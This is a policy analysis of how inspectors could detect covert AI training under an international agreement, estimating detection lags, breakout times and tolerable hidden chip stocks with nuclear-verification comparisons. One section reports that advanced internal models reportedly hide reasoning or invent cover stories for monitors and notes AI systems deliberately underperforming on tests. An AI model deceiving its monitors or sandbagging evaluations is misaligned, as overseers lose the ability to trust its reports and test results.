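*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that covert AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons programmes. Chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and much of the work needs few of them. Scher cites an analysis of two well-documented AI models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers developed about half of the models' new methods with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher considers a cluster that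 small effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a project aiming to reach the frontier has to run bigger tests, which are easier to find.

Only a small number of people can do this research. Scher estimates between thousands and tens of thousands, few enough for an intelligence agency to notice if several hundred of them changed jobs and stopped publishing. Anyone who knows of a project can also reveal it, and *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on whether a company could hide a sudden acceleration in its AI research, notes that the risk of leaks grows with the number of people who know and with the importance of the secret. Inspectors' work may get harder as AI systems take over more of the research, because a violator can copy these systems freely and they are much harder to detect than human researchers.

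A rival's released products are a poor guide to its progress. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than any they have released. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem open since 1859, and outsiders learned what the model could do when the company chose to announce the proof. It is unclear how many months separate the internal models from the public ones. A government that judged a foreign laboratory by its releases would detect its progress at least that many months late, and a secret state project might release nothing.

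More than two dozen people spoke to Mills, so large AI projects do leak. But they were employees of private companies taking part in a public debate, whereas staff in a secret state programme would risk prison or worse for doing the same.

### Tests that detect capabilities late

Even a developer with full access to its own model may not know what the model can do, because a dangerous capability can be present for some time before any test reveals it. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this delay mathematically.

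They put danger on a single scale, *y*, and assume that evaluators can rank their tests by the level of danger each one detects. At every level the tests have a sensitivity *r(y)*, which is the rate at which they catch a system that has reached that level. The evaluators' estimate is the most severe level that any test has caught. Tests miss things, so the estimate is usually below the true level. If the true level is y_t, the probability that the estimate is no higher than some level ŷ is:

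F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral taken from ŷ to y_t

The integral adds up the sensitivity of all the tests between the two levels. If sensitivity is a constant *k* and the system is a distance *x* past the danger threshold, the probability that it still tests below the threshold is e^(−kx).

Bova and colleagues define the lag as the average time between the system crossing the threshold and the estimate first exceeding it, counting only cases where the tests catch the crossing. They separately calculate the chance that the tests miss it. They measure time in steps of AI progress, each of which raises the danger by one point on a ten-point scale.

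With the threshold at 5 and equally good tests at every level, a sensitive set of tests had an expected lag of 0.5 steps. A set with a quarter of that sensitivity had an expected lag of 1.5 steps and a chance of just under 10 percent of missing the crossing. The researchers then made the tests much weaker above level 6, as if evaluators had run out of resources for harder ones. The sensitive set still did well, but the other set now missed the crossing 40 percent of the time. Its expected lag fell to 1.27 steps because evaluators now missed many crossings they would have caught late, and the average excludes missed crossings. When the researchers moved the threshold above the level where testing weakens, the chance of missing the crossing rose past 80 percent.

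An average lag can therefore look shorter as detection gets worse. The historical lags have the same flaw because they leave out violations that nobody found.

In a follow-up, *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, Bova (2025) simulated evaluators with limited budgets. The simulation assumes that the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles about every seven months, and that doubling a task's length doubles the cost of testing it. Evaluators who run short of money drop the longest tasks first. The danger threshold is the ability to complete tasks that take a person roughly two weeks. Bova compared two ways of scoring the results. Evaluators who used a weighted score of the tasks solved detected the crossing late, or sometimes never, unless they had close to the full budget. Evaluators who fitted a curve of success rate against task length, and used it to estimate the length at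 which a system succeeds half the time, detected the crossing on time even with large budget cuts. Changing the scoring method can therefore remove some of the lag at little cost.

The 2024 model leaves out false alarms and AI systems that deliberately do badly on tests. The second omission is becoming more serious because, according to Mills, researchers say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them. Test delays matter most in agreements that cap capabilities, where inspectors can test declared systems but not secret ones, and a slow test uses up the margin without anyone noticing.

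### A simple model of discovery

The formula e^(−kx) also works with months in place of steps of AI progress. It comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before an event such as a death or a mechanical failure. The *hazard rate* is the rate at which the event happens among cases where it has not happened yet. If a covert project faces a constant hazard rate of discovery *h* per month, the probability that it remains unseen after *t* months is:

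S(t) = e^(−ht)

The median lag is the time at which this probability falls to one half, which is 0.693 divided by *h*. A 12-month median therefore gives *h* = 0.693 / 12 = 0.058 a month, or a little under a 6 percent chance of discovery each month. Half of all projects remain undetected after one year, a quarter after two years and an eighth after three. One in ten remains undetected for more than 40 months. The average lag is 17 months, longer than the median because a few projects remain undetected for a very long time.

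In the illustrative agreement, the secret run passes the threshold after nine and a half months and a response takes six. The other state can stop the run in time only if it becomes confident within the first three and a half months. The table shows how often that happens for different median lags. The last row uses the median of the seven historical violations.

| Median lag | Hazard rate per month | Finding within 3.5 months, in time to respond | Finding within 9.5 months, before the run passes the threshold | Still unseen after 36 months |
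|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.116 | 33% | 67% | 2% |
| 12 months | 0.058 | 18% | 42% | 13% |
| 24 months | 0.029 | 10% | 24% | 35% |
| 72 months | 0.010 | 3% | 9% | 71% |

With the 12-month median lag, the other state stops fewer than one run in five. Cutting the median to 6 months raises the share only to one in three.

The model also shows what a new source of information is worth. A project stays hidden only if it escapes every source, so if the sources are independent, the probabilities multiply and the hazard rates add:

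h = h₁ + h₂ + h₃

If satellite images, trade records and informants, each used alone, would take a median of 36 months to expose a project, the three together would take 12. A fourth source of the same quality would cut the median to 9 months, and a fifth to just over 7, so each added source helps less than the one before.

### Where the model misleads

Discovery takes at least two steps, a first indication and a confident finding, but the model combines them into one. If each step has the same constant rate and the whole process still has a median of 12 months, the chance of a confident finding within three and a half months drops from 18 percent to about 9 percent, because both steps must happen quickly. The median does not show this difference, which matters because early findings are the ones that protect the other state.

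The hazard rate also depends on what the violator does. A small project has fewer staff and may be too small for satellites to detect. In the example with three sources, a violator who splits the chips among sites of less than 10 megawatts might evade the satellites, which would lengthen the median from 12 months to 18. If AI systems also did most of the research and this halved the rate at which informants came forward, the median would rise to 24 months. But more sites need more guards, technicians and landlords, any of whom could talk.

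Sources can also fail together. One well-placed double agent could learn what all of an agency's sources are looking for, and analysts can share a wrong assumption, as when few looked for the method Iraq was using to enrich uranium. AI may add another shared weakness. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap to collect but flood it with disinformation and noise, making human sources more important. If the three sources in the example always succeeded or failed at the same time, the median would be 36 months rather than 12. The real figure would probably be in between.

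Differences in how well violators hide matter most for long lags. Suppose that 30 percent of covert projects are very well hidden and face a hazard rate of only 0.01 a month, while the rest face about 0.09. The median lag is still 12 months, but 17 percent of projects go undetected for at least five years, compared with 3 percent in the simple model. Nearly all of these are well-hidden projects. A designer who knows only the median can't tell which case applies. Time without a discovery is also weak reassurance, because the projects that remain are the hardest to find.

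### How long could a covert project last?

The most detailed optimistic case comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten by a contributor to the scenario, explains that most chips are in sites too big to hide and that sales records would lead to most of the others. The group estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has computing power equal to about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The group is very confident that better lie detectors and monitoring technology would expose such a project by 2040. It is less sure without those tools, but still thinks discovery is very likely.

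Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic about smaller projects. They divide enforcement into monitoring declared chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones, and argue that the search for hidden chips would fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls. Smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings, employ fewer people and leave fewer records, and there are many more buildings to check. If Koopmanschap and Barten are right, a project with a few thousand chips could go undetected for years, and one with the 8 H100e that Scher describes might never be found.

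These positions are closer than they look, because much of the dispute is about how much compute a dangerous project needs. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that once someone can train a dangerous system on academic-grade hardware, the two countries could no longer make a deal that works without trust, because anyone might be hiding a few supercomputers. The AI Futures Project is confident about a project five times the size of the one in the illustrative agreement, while Koopmanschap and Barten worry about projects a tenth of that size or less. For 100,000 H100e, a median lag of 12 months seems defensible if the chips sit in one building that satellites can photograph, but it is probably optimistic if a competent intelligence service has spread them over a dozen sites.

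Governments could use evidence they already have to help estimate detection lags. Customs and intelligence files on chip smuggling record when each shipment took place, when the first tip arrived and when officials became sure. Those dates would give a distribution of lags for real attempts at concealment, though only for those that were detected.

Trials would show more about how cluster size affects the lag. A government could secretly set up clusters of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 H100e and time how long its own analysts, or an ally's, took to find them. The analysts would know there was something to find, so the results would be a lower limit on the real lag. If they missed a 10,000-H100e cluster for two years in friendly territory, there would be little reason to expect to find one quickly in a hostile country.

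Two independent search teams could also estimate how many sites both had missed, using the method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose one team lists 300 data centres in a region and the other lists 200, with 150 on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's sites, so it has probably found about half of all the sites, which puts the total at about 400. The teams have listed 350 different sites between them, so about 50 remain unseen. The estimate is too low if the same sites are hard for both teams to find, which is likely when someone has hidden them on purpose.

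## Estimating breakout time

A detection lag of a year or two is tolerable only if a violator needs longer than that to break out, so designers need to estimate breakout time. Nuclear inspectors have used such estimates since the 1970s. Much of their method applies to AI, including its best-known blind spot.

### How the IAEA sets its deadlines

The IAEA assigns two numbers to each kind of nuclear material. A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount at which the agency cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb, allowing for processing losses. A *timeliness goal* is the longest the agency wants to take to detect that a state has diverted that much. The agency derives the goal from the *conversion time*, its estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb.

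| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Days to weeks | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

Inspectors plan their visits around these goals. They spend most of their effort on the material a state could turn into a weapon fastest, and accept a detection lag of up to a year for material that a state would still have to enrich.

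The International Atomic Energy Agency's estimates of how much nuclear material a bomb requires have barely changed since the 1970s, and critics consider them too high. The agency's figure for plutonium is 8 kg, but the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg. In the 1990s Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council argued that the agency should cut its figures to about an eighth. Algorithmic progress would make an AI threshold in FLOP outdated much faster.

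### One year in the 2015 Iran deal

In negotiating the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers, American negotiators first decided that Iran should need at least a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. They then set the limits on equipment to meet that target.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that fuels a bomb, from 0.7 percent in natural uranium to about 90 percent. Engineers measure the effort in *separative work units* (SWU). Starting from natural uranium, one significant quantity takes some 5,000 SWU. The IR-1, Iran's basic centrifuge, performs about 0.9 SWU a year, and the deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 of them:

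5,060 × 0.9 ≈ 4,550 SWU a year

5,000 ÷ 4,550 ≈ 1.1 years, or about 13 months

That figure holds only if Iran starts from natural uranium. Enriching uranium to 3.67 percent, the highest level the deal allowed, takes about 70 percent of the work of reaching weapons grade. A state with about 840 kg of such uranium needs only about 1,450 SWU more, which 5,060 IR-1s would perform in less than four months. The deal therefore capped the stockpile at 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, which contains about 200 kg of uranium. Starting with that stockpile, about a quarter of what one bomb would need, shortens the estimate from 13 months to about 11. Before the deal, Iran had roughly 10,000 centrifuges running and several tonnes of low-enriched uranium, so the same arithmetic gives about two months, close to the two to three months that American officials quoted at the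 time.

Critics objected that the one-year breakout estimate applied only to declared plants. Inspectors visited Natanz so often that they would probably have noticed a dash for weapons-grade uranium there within weeks, so a government that wanted a bomb had good reason to enrich in secret somewhere else. Analysts call this *sneakout*, and Iran had already built both Natanz and Fordow in secret. Defenders of the deal replied that inspectors would also monitor uranium mills for 25 years and centrifuge rotor production for 20, so a secret plant would need its own secret supplies. But that protection is hard to express in months, and the public debate was mostly about the one-year figure.

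An AI agreement needs two breakout-time estimates from the start. One is for *covert breakout*, in which the violator uses hidden chips. The other is for *open breakout*, in which a party leaves the agreement and uses its declared chips for forbidden work.

### From centrifuges to chips

The covert calculation has the same form as the Iranian one, with FLOP in place of separative work and chips in place of centrifuges. In the illustrative agreement, one H100e delivers 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP a year. So:

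run time in years = FLOP required ÷ (number of chips × 1.26 × 10^22)

A run on the 100,000 hidden chips takes nine and a half months. The other state has a 42 percent chance of finding the run before it ends and an 18 percent chance of finding it in time to respond.

An already trained model is AI's counterpart to the uranium stockpile. A violator may be able to start from one that its developer published or that spies copied. If that model represented 70 percent of the required work, as 3.67 percent uranium does, and the violator could simply continue training it, the run would shrink from nine and a half months to under three. Further training probably doesn't add up this simply. Still, if an agreement limits chips but leaves the files of advanced models poorly guarded, its real breakout time could be much shorter than its designers calculated.

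### Waiting for better methods

With 10,000 hidden chips, the same run would take 95 months. A sensible violator would delay it, because methods improve over eight years and a later run could be much smaller.

Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year. A violator who waits *s* years and then trains with the best methods of that moment finishes after:

total time = s + K / 3^s

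Here *K* is the number of years the run would take if it began immediately, which is 7.9 for 10,000 chips. The total time is shortest when 3^s equals K × ln 3, so the best wait is 1.97 years. The run then takes 1 / ln 3 years, or 10.9 months, and the violator finishes after about 35 months, including the wait.

If training efficiency triples each year, the run takes 10.9 months whenever waiting for better methods lets the violator finish sooner. Having fewer chips lengthens the wait but not the run. A hidden stock one-tenth the size adds about 2.1 years to the total, so 1,000 chips would need five years. With 100,000 chips, the run would already take less than 10.9 months, so the violator would finish soonest by starting immediately. A violator who could adopt each new method mid-run without losing earlier progress would finish even sooner, in about 25 months with 10,000 chips.

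By the time the delayed run begins, it needs only 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. That is well under the illustrative agreement's threshold, so inspectors would have no violation to find. If the parties instead lowered the threshold as methods improved, the other state would have a 47 percent chance of finding the run before it ended and a 25 percent chance of finding it in time to respond. If holding undeclared chips were itself a violation, inspectors could also detect the project during the wait, which would raise the chance of finding it in time to 81 percent. All three percentages assume that 10,000 chips are as easy to find as 100,000, which is doubtful. With a median detection lag of 36 months, the 81 percent falls to 42 percent.

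The threefold rate is close to the best-known estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Its range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time would put the breakout time for 10,000 chips between 26 and 51 months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) suggests slower progress, which would give inspectors more time. It accounted for a gain of nearly 7,000 times between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.2 times a year. Most of that came from one design change whose advantage grows with model size, and at small scale the explained gain was less than 100 times, or about 1.5 times a year. A covert project is short of compute, so the small-scale rate may be the better guide. But AI systems that do AI research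 could push the rate well above threefold a year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Length of the run | Total time with 10,000 chips | FLOP the run uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 30 months | 64 months | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| 2.2 times | 15 months | 43 months | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 3 times | 11 months | 35 months | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 10 times | 5 months | 20 months | 5.5 × 10^25 |

Hidden chips also wear out. If they lasted five years on average under continuous use, 10,000 of them could perform at most about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in total, and a violator using the original methods would not reach 10^27. There is little public evidence on how long AI chips last, so this limit is a weak basis for an agreement.

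### How many chips could a party hide?

Published guesses about the number of hidden chips range from well below to well above the 100,000 in the illustrative agreement. Plan A estimates how much compute China could keep hidden if it competently diverted chips for a year before the deal and the United States competently looked for them. Its 80 percent confidence interval is 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute, with a median of 1.5 million H100e. These figures are for the initial stock and don't account for the chance that someone finds it later.

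The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt work on *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds human abilities, until they can develop it safely. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would limit the size of training runs and track chips. In MIRI's reply to the objection that states would cheat, a member of the team that wrote the treaty guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100e would escape tracking, but adds that nobody knows. Some would be chips that a state hid before signing. Others might be gaming processors that a violator bought in bulk and modified, though inspectors could detect that fairly easily.

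| Hidden chips | Time for a run of 10^27 FLOP, starting at once | FLOP performed in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 95 months | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 H100e | 9.5 months | 1.9 × 10^27 |
| 500,000 H100e | 58 days | 9.5 × 10^27 |
| 1.5 million H100e | 19 days | 2.8 × 10^28 |

The last column covers the illustrative agreement's 12-month median detection lag and six-month response. The compute available to a violator in that time differs by a factor of 150 between the low end of the MIRI guess and the Plan A median.

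Some of the difference comes from timing. Plan A's deal takes hold around 2030, and the scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029. One percent of that stock is 2 million H100e, and an earlier deal would leave fewer chips to hide. Past smuggling suggests that the higher figure is plausible. Epoch AI estimates with 90 percent confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e were smuggled to China through 2025, though those chips only had to get past export controls. A stock of 1.5 million H100e would also be hard to house, because it would draw more than 300 megawatts even with the newest and most efficient chips.

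### Why one run is not the whole project

Plan A's other main estimate, given in *Introducing Plan A*, is that a state that hid 1.5 percent of its compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals. This looks strange if 1.5 million hidden chips could pass the threshold in 19 days.

The two figures have different endpoints. A run of 10^27 FLOP reproduces a capability that developers already know how to build. It is only about two and a half times the size of the largest training run known in mid-2025, which Berg and Ho (2025) put at 4 × 10^26 FLOP in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* A decisive advantage would require systems that nobody has built yet, so the covert project would have to find the methods itself by testing many ideas in small experiments, discarding most of them and repeating the promising ones at larger scale.

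In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a reader asked why a covert project would need ten years or more to reach superintelligence when the scenario's pause begins only about a year before the leading companies would have reached it. A forecaster replied that compute drives research, and that the covert project's 500,000 H100e are a small fraction of the 100 million or so used for AI research elsewhere.

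The group's rule of thumb, as its critics quote it, is that ten times as much compute makes AI-driven research about five times as fast. In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the team also comments that the covert project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading laboratories had before the deal. By the same rule, that would slow research by a factor of about 11, so one year's work would take about 11 years. This is close to the published figure, but the check is rough because the rule describes what happens as compute grows.

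The estimate depends heavily on how research speed scales with compute. The covert project would need less than three years if ten times the compute only doubled the speed of research, but 30 years if speed rose in proportion to compute.

The evidence on the rule is mixed. Much of the research needs few chips, as Scher noted, and MIRI estimates that limits on chips might screen out only about a third of new methods. But a project with few chips can run few of the large tests that those methods still have to pass. Researchers may matter as much as chips. The same MIRI researcher guesses that progress in methods would fall to about a third of its present rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped work, and a covert project could probably recruit few of them.

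AI systems that do research would weaken both constraints. The covert project could run existing models as researchers on its hidden chips, though those chips would then be unavailable for experiments. It could also try to use the stronger models still sold publicly under the agreement, but the AI Futures Project expects monitors to catch this by checking what those models are asked to do. Overall, it puts the chance of a covert project secretly reaching AI better than top human experts before 2040 at about 10 percent.

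That estimate also depends on how many ideas a covert project can get from legal laboratories. Plan A requires companies to publish their research methods, and a covert project could read everything they published. The forecasters accept this, and it is one of their main reasons for wanting progress to come from more chips instead of better methods, since a covert project can copy published methods but not a data centre.

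A large enough algorithmic breakthrough would invalidate the estimate of breakout time. Some estimates put the processing power of a human brain at about 10^15 FLOP per second, the peak speed of one H100e. If someone found a method as efficient as the brain, 1.5 million hidden chips could support something like a million artificial researchers. A member of the Plan A team responded to a similar concern by noting that people have long tried and failed to design brain-like systems, and that sudden advances using far less compute than the frontier have been rare. This argument is reasonable for the next few years but weaker for an agreement meant to last for decades.

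Whether a covert project gains a decisive lead depends on how advanced its rivals' AI is. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, write that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with legal ones. The same project would matter more if the legal ones stopped advancing. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one of the forecasters said that 100,000 hidden processors would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A but might bring more under a complete shutdown. In that case, by 2040 the covert project could have improved its methods ten- or a hundredfold and be a few years from automating AI research, while its rivals had no advanced AI. A critic who favoured a shutdown replied that spies would more likely than not have found the project by then, and that its processors would probably fail after about five years.

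A designer therefore has to decide what the agreement should prevent before choosing between a breakout estimate of months and one of decades. If the danger is a known capability, such as a model that can help make a biological weapon, the run time is the right measure and the breakout time is short. If the danger is one state's permanent dominance, the research estimate applies, which is uncertain by at least a factor of three either way.

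Governments could try to narrow that uncertainty with a supervised *shadow project*, given as many chips as a covert effort might have, to see how far such an effort could get. The idea came up in criticism of the MIRI treaty, on the grounds that governments that halt AI development would otherwise have no idea what a cheat could achieve. The MIRI researcher has mixed feelings about it. The project would resemble the security tests in which companies hire people to break into their systems, but it might also mean building dangerous AI to learn how long that takes.

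### Open breakout

If a party leaves the agreement openly, the detection lag almost disappears, but the party can use every chip it has. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is 660,000 H100e, about a third of China's total at the end of 2025, so that total was about 2 million H100e. At the speeds in the illustrative agreement, that many chips perform 10^27 FLOP in two weeks. If the response still takes six months, it comes five and a half months after the party reaches 10^27 FLOP, even if the other side knows on the first day.

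The United States could move faster. Berg and Ho projected in July 2025 that a national project could pool about 27 million H100e by the end of 2027 and complete a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. At the illustrative speed, those chips would pass 10^27 FLOP in about a day. Berg and Ho calculate that pooling would multiply the compute behind the largest project by four or five, even without new power stations.

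A real breakout would take longer than this calculation implies. Berg and Ho warn that a large jump in scale needs time-consuming trial runs, and suggest that this may be one reason OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected. Operators would also have to move the chips off their ordinary work and connect them for training. Similarly, analysts estimating Iran's breakout time had to guess how fast it could reinstall the roughly 13,000 dismantled centrifuges it kept in monitored storage.

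If an agreement lets the stock of chips keep growing, open breakout can become faster the longer the agreement lasts. Tom Davidson makes this objection to Plan A in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. The plan pauses software improvements from about 2030 to prevent an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems design better successors at an accelerating rate, while the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the rule of thumb that ten times the compute gives five times the speed, an intelligence explosion would run 25 times faster if the deal collapsed in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The defector could also use methods that had been published but forbidden, and more companies and countries would own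 enough chips to try.

The danger is real by the forecasters' own estimates. They put the chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades before 2040 at about 50 percent, five times the chance they give to a successful covert project. How much the extra speed matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been anyway. Davidson concedes that someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is 99 percent likely to kill everyone would lose little if it happened faster. But the deal could make things much worse for someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent and thinks chips would otherwise have been too scarce for an explosion.

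Plan A addresses this problem with *mutually assured compute destruction*. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each side's chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other government to keep working. A state that detected a breakout could stop the messages and destroy the data centres, so the response time would fall from months to hours or days.

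Davidson doubts that a delay of days would be short enough. A defector might finish in that time, or copy its models and methods to safety before the data centres were destroyed. It could also use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Deciding to respond might take even longer, because the cheated government would have to destroy an enormous part of both economies. If it deliberated for a few days, it would be too late.

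A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some research steps take a fixed time however many chips a project owns. An experiment that needs a week to show its result, for example, can't be sped up by adding chips. Fitting a year of research into a day would mean finding a way around almost every such step on the first attempt, which makes a one-day explosion hard to believe. But even a two-month explosion would finish before the six-month response in the illustrative case, so ruling out a one-day explosion would not be enough to protect that agreement.

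Davidson suggests instead stopping chip production and letting capability rise slowly through better software. Open breakout would then take longer, because there would be fewer chips to seize. Covert breakout would take less time, because software, unlike chips, leaks to hidden projects, though Davidson thinks tighter security and methods that work only on very large clusters would limit this effect. More chips would also make it practical to use large models that reason in readable text, which the AI Futures Project considers safer than small models that do not. Davidson is unsure which course is safer overall but would begin with software, because governments can add chips later much more easily than they can persuade anyone to destroy them.

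## Choosing limits that leave time to respond

Designers can also start the breakout calculation from an estimate of the lag and work out how many hidden chips the agreement can tolerate. They can then choose limits to keep the hidden stock below that number.

### How many hidden chips are too many?

An agreement breaks even when a violator's breakout time equals the detection lag plus the response time, which is 18 months in the illustrative case. If methods stand still, the largest tolerable stock is the one that needs exactly that long to perform 10^27 FLOP:

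10^27 ÷ (1.26 × 10^22 FLOP per chip per year × 1.5 years) ≈ 53,000 H100e

The 100,000 hidden chips in the illustrative agreement are nearly twice that.

If methods improve, a violator can do better by waiting. Setting the best total time for a patient violator equal to the lag plus response, and solving for the number of chips, gives:

tolerable chips = 79,000 × e × ln g ÷ g^T

With today's methods, 79,000 chips could finish the run in one year. If detection takes a year, the response takes six months, and better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, the limit is about 46,000 chips. If detection takes three years and the response still takes six months, the limit is about 23,000 chips if methods don't improve and about 5,000 if they improve threefold a year.

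Each extra year of lag divides the tolerable number of chips by *g*, because *T* is an exponent. If *g* is 3, a violator with a third as many chips can wait one year, until the job needs a third of the compute, and then finish it in a run of the same length. Having a third of the chips therefore delays the violator by exactly one year, and an extra year of lag offsets that delay.

| Lag plus response | Methods stand still | Improve 2.2 times a year | Improve 3 times | Improve 10 times |
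|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 79,000 | 79,000 | 79,000 | 50,000 |
| 18 months | 53,000 | 52,000 | 46,000 | 16,000 |
| 30 months | 32,000 | 24,000 | 15,000 | 1,600 |
| 42 months | 23,000 | 11,000 | 5,000 | 160 |
| 54 months | 18,000 | 4,900 | 1,700 | 16 |

The rate of progress hardly matters when the detection lag is short, but it matters more than any other factor in the table when the lag is three years or more.

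These break-even numbers use the median lag. Under the simple model of discovery, a designer who wants to respond in time to nine out of ten violations must plan for a 40-month lag. The tolerable stock is then about 21,000 H100e with fixed methods and 3,500 with threefold progress.

The columns with progress also assume that hiding chips is itself a violation, so the time available for detection includes the time the violator spends waiting. The illustrative agreement bans only undeclared runs, so it needs a second rule against holding undeclared chips.

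Published guesses about hidden stocks range from 10,000 H100e to a median of 1.5 million. The illustrative agreement could tolerate the low figure but not the high one. It could tolerate 1.5 million hidden chips for 18 months with threefold progress only if the capability the parties fear required at least 3.3 × 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, which is 33 times the agreement's threshold.

### What the parties can limit

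A limit on the size of single training runs works mainly by reducing a violator's head start. Suppose the dangerous capability needs 10^27 FLOP and the agreement permits runs of up to 9 × 10^26. A state could train a legal model to that limit, copy it to 100,000 hidden chips and finish training there in 29 days. If the agreement permits only 10^26, finishing takes eight and a half months. Both times assume that the violator can simply continue the earlier run, which is optimistic for the violator. Even with no head start, the hidden chips could do all the training in nine and a half months, so tightening the limit further gains less than a month. To get more time to respond than that, the parties would have to reduce the hidden stock, slow the improvement of methods, or find violations sooner.

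Low limits do help in another way, because breakout time is counted from the start of the violation. If an agreement forbids small early steps, a violator breaks it while still far from anything dangerous, and inspectors have more kinds of evidence to look for.

A limit on total compute protects against open breakout, in which a defector can use every chip it owns for the six months before a response takes effect. About 160,000 H100e could perform 10^27 FLOP in that time, so each state would have to hold fewer chips than that. China had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. Few states would scrap more than nine-tenths of their chips, so an agreement aimed at a known capability needs a much faster response or a way to stop a defector from quickly using its declared chips.

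Restrictions on research into better methods help most when the lag is long. If they cut progress to a third of its present pace, or about 1.4 times a year, the tolerable stock would rise from 5,000 chips to 22,000 with a 42-month lag, but only from 46,000 to 53,000 with an 18-month lag. But research is also the hardest activity for outsiders to see. Scher considered experiments on eight chips effectively undetectable, so if hidden chips take a long time to find, hidden research probably takes even longer.

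Limits on chip production work slowly because they don't remove chips that are already hidden, but they stop the hidden stock from growing and prevent a violator from replacing worn-out chips. If chips last five years, a stock of fewer than 16,000 would wear out before it finished the run, so the agreement could tolerate it however long detection took. This holds only if training methods don't improve, because a violator can store chips unused while methods get better.

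The parties can also cap the capability of the systems they permit. Such a cap works like a limit on run size, and its usefulness depends on whether anyone can measure capability reliably.

### Three designs

Under Plan A, with nearly all chips under joint monitoring, the United States and China would agree on a ceiling on AI capability. Both would raise it at the same time and rate, as *Introducing Plan A* explains, and the permitted systems would be available to everyone in the world. In the mid-2030s, the two countries would pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on safety. By then, stealing a permitted system would give the thief a valuable head start, so the data centres would have so little outgoing bandwidth that copying a model over the network would take decades.

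Plan A tolerates far more hidden chips than the 46,000 in the illustrative case because it measures breakout by the time a covert project needs to gain a decisive lead, rather than the time it needs to reproduce a known capability.

Davidson objects, in a piece published by Forethought, that a growing stock of legal chips speeds up open breakout. Plan A's answer is the threat to destroy a defector's data centres. A critic in the online discussion objected that companies, which Plan A requires to publish their research, might publish a method efficient enough to build dangerous AI on modest hardware. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the plan already tries to slow the improvement of methods, and that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety claims. The member was open to restrictions if there were political will and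 someone could reduce these drawbacks. The critic wanted Chinese and American officials stationed in each other's laboratories, with research kept secret from everyone else. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then know any very efficient method and could each use it without the other's knowledge.

MIRI's halt would set much lower limits. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. States would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance, with their code. Further training of an existing model could use at most 10^23 FLOP, which would reduce the head start that existing models give a state using its declared chips. Any cluster with more than 16 H100e, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to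 be in a declared site within 120 days. The annotations describe these numbers as guesses.

A cluster at the 16-chip limit, running at 40 percent utilization, would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP with today's methods. Reaching 10^27 would take about nine years if methods improved threefold a year, and about 23 if progress slowed to a third of that pace. Small legal clusters would therefore become a threat within a decade unless the treaty slowed research. The draft bans most of that research, including work on better training methods, training across scattered or consumer hardware, and more efficient chips.

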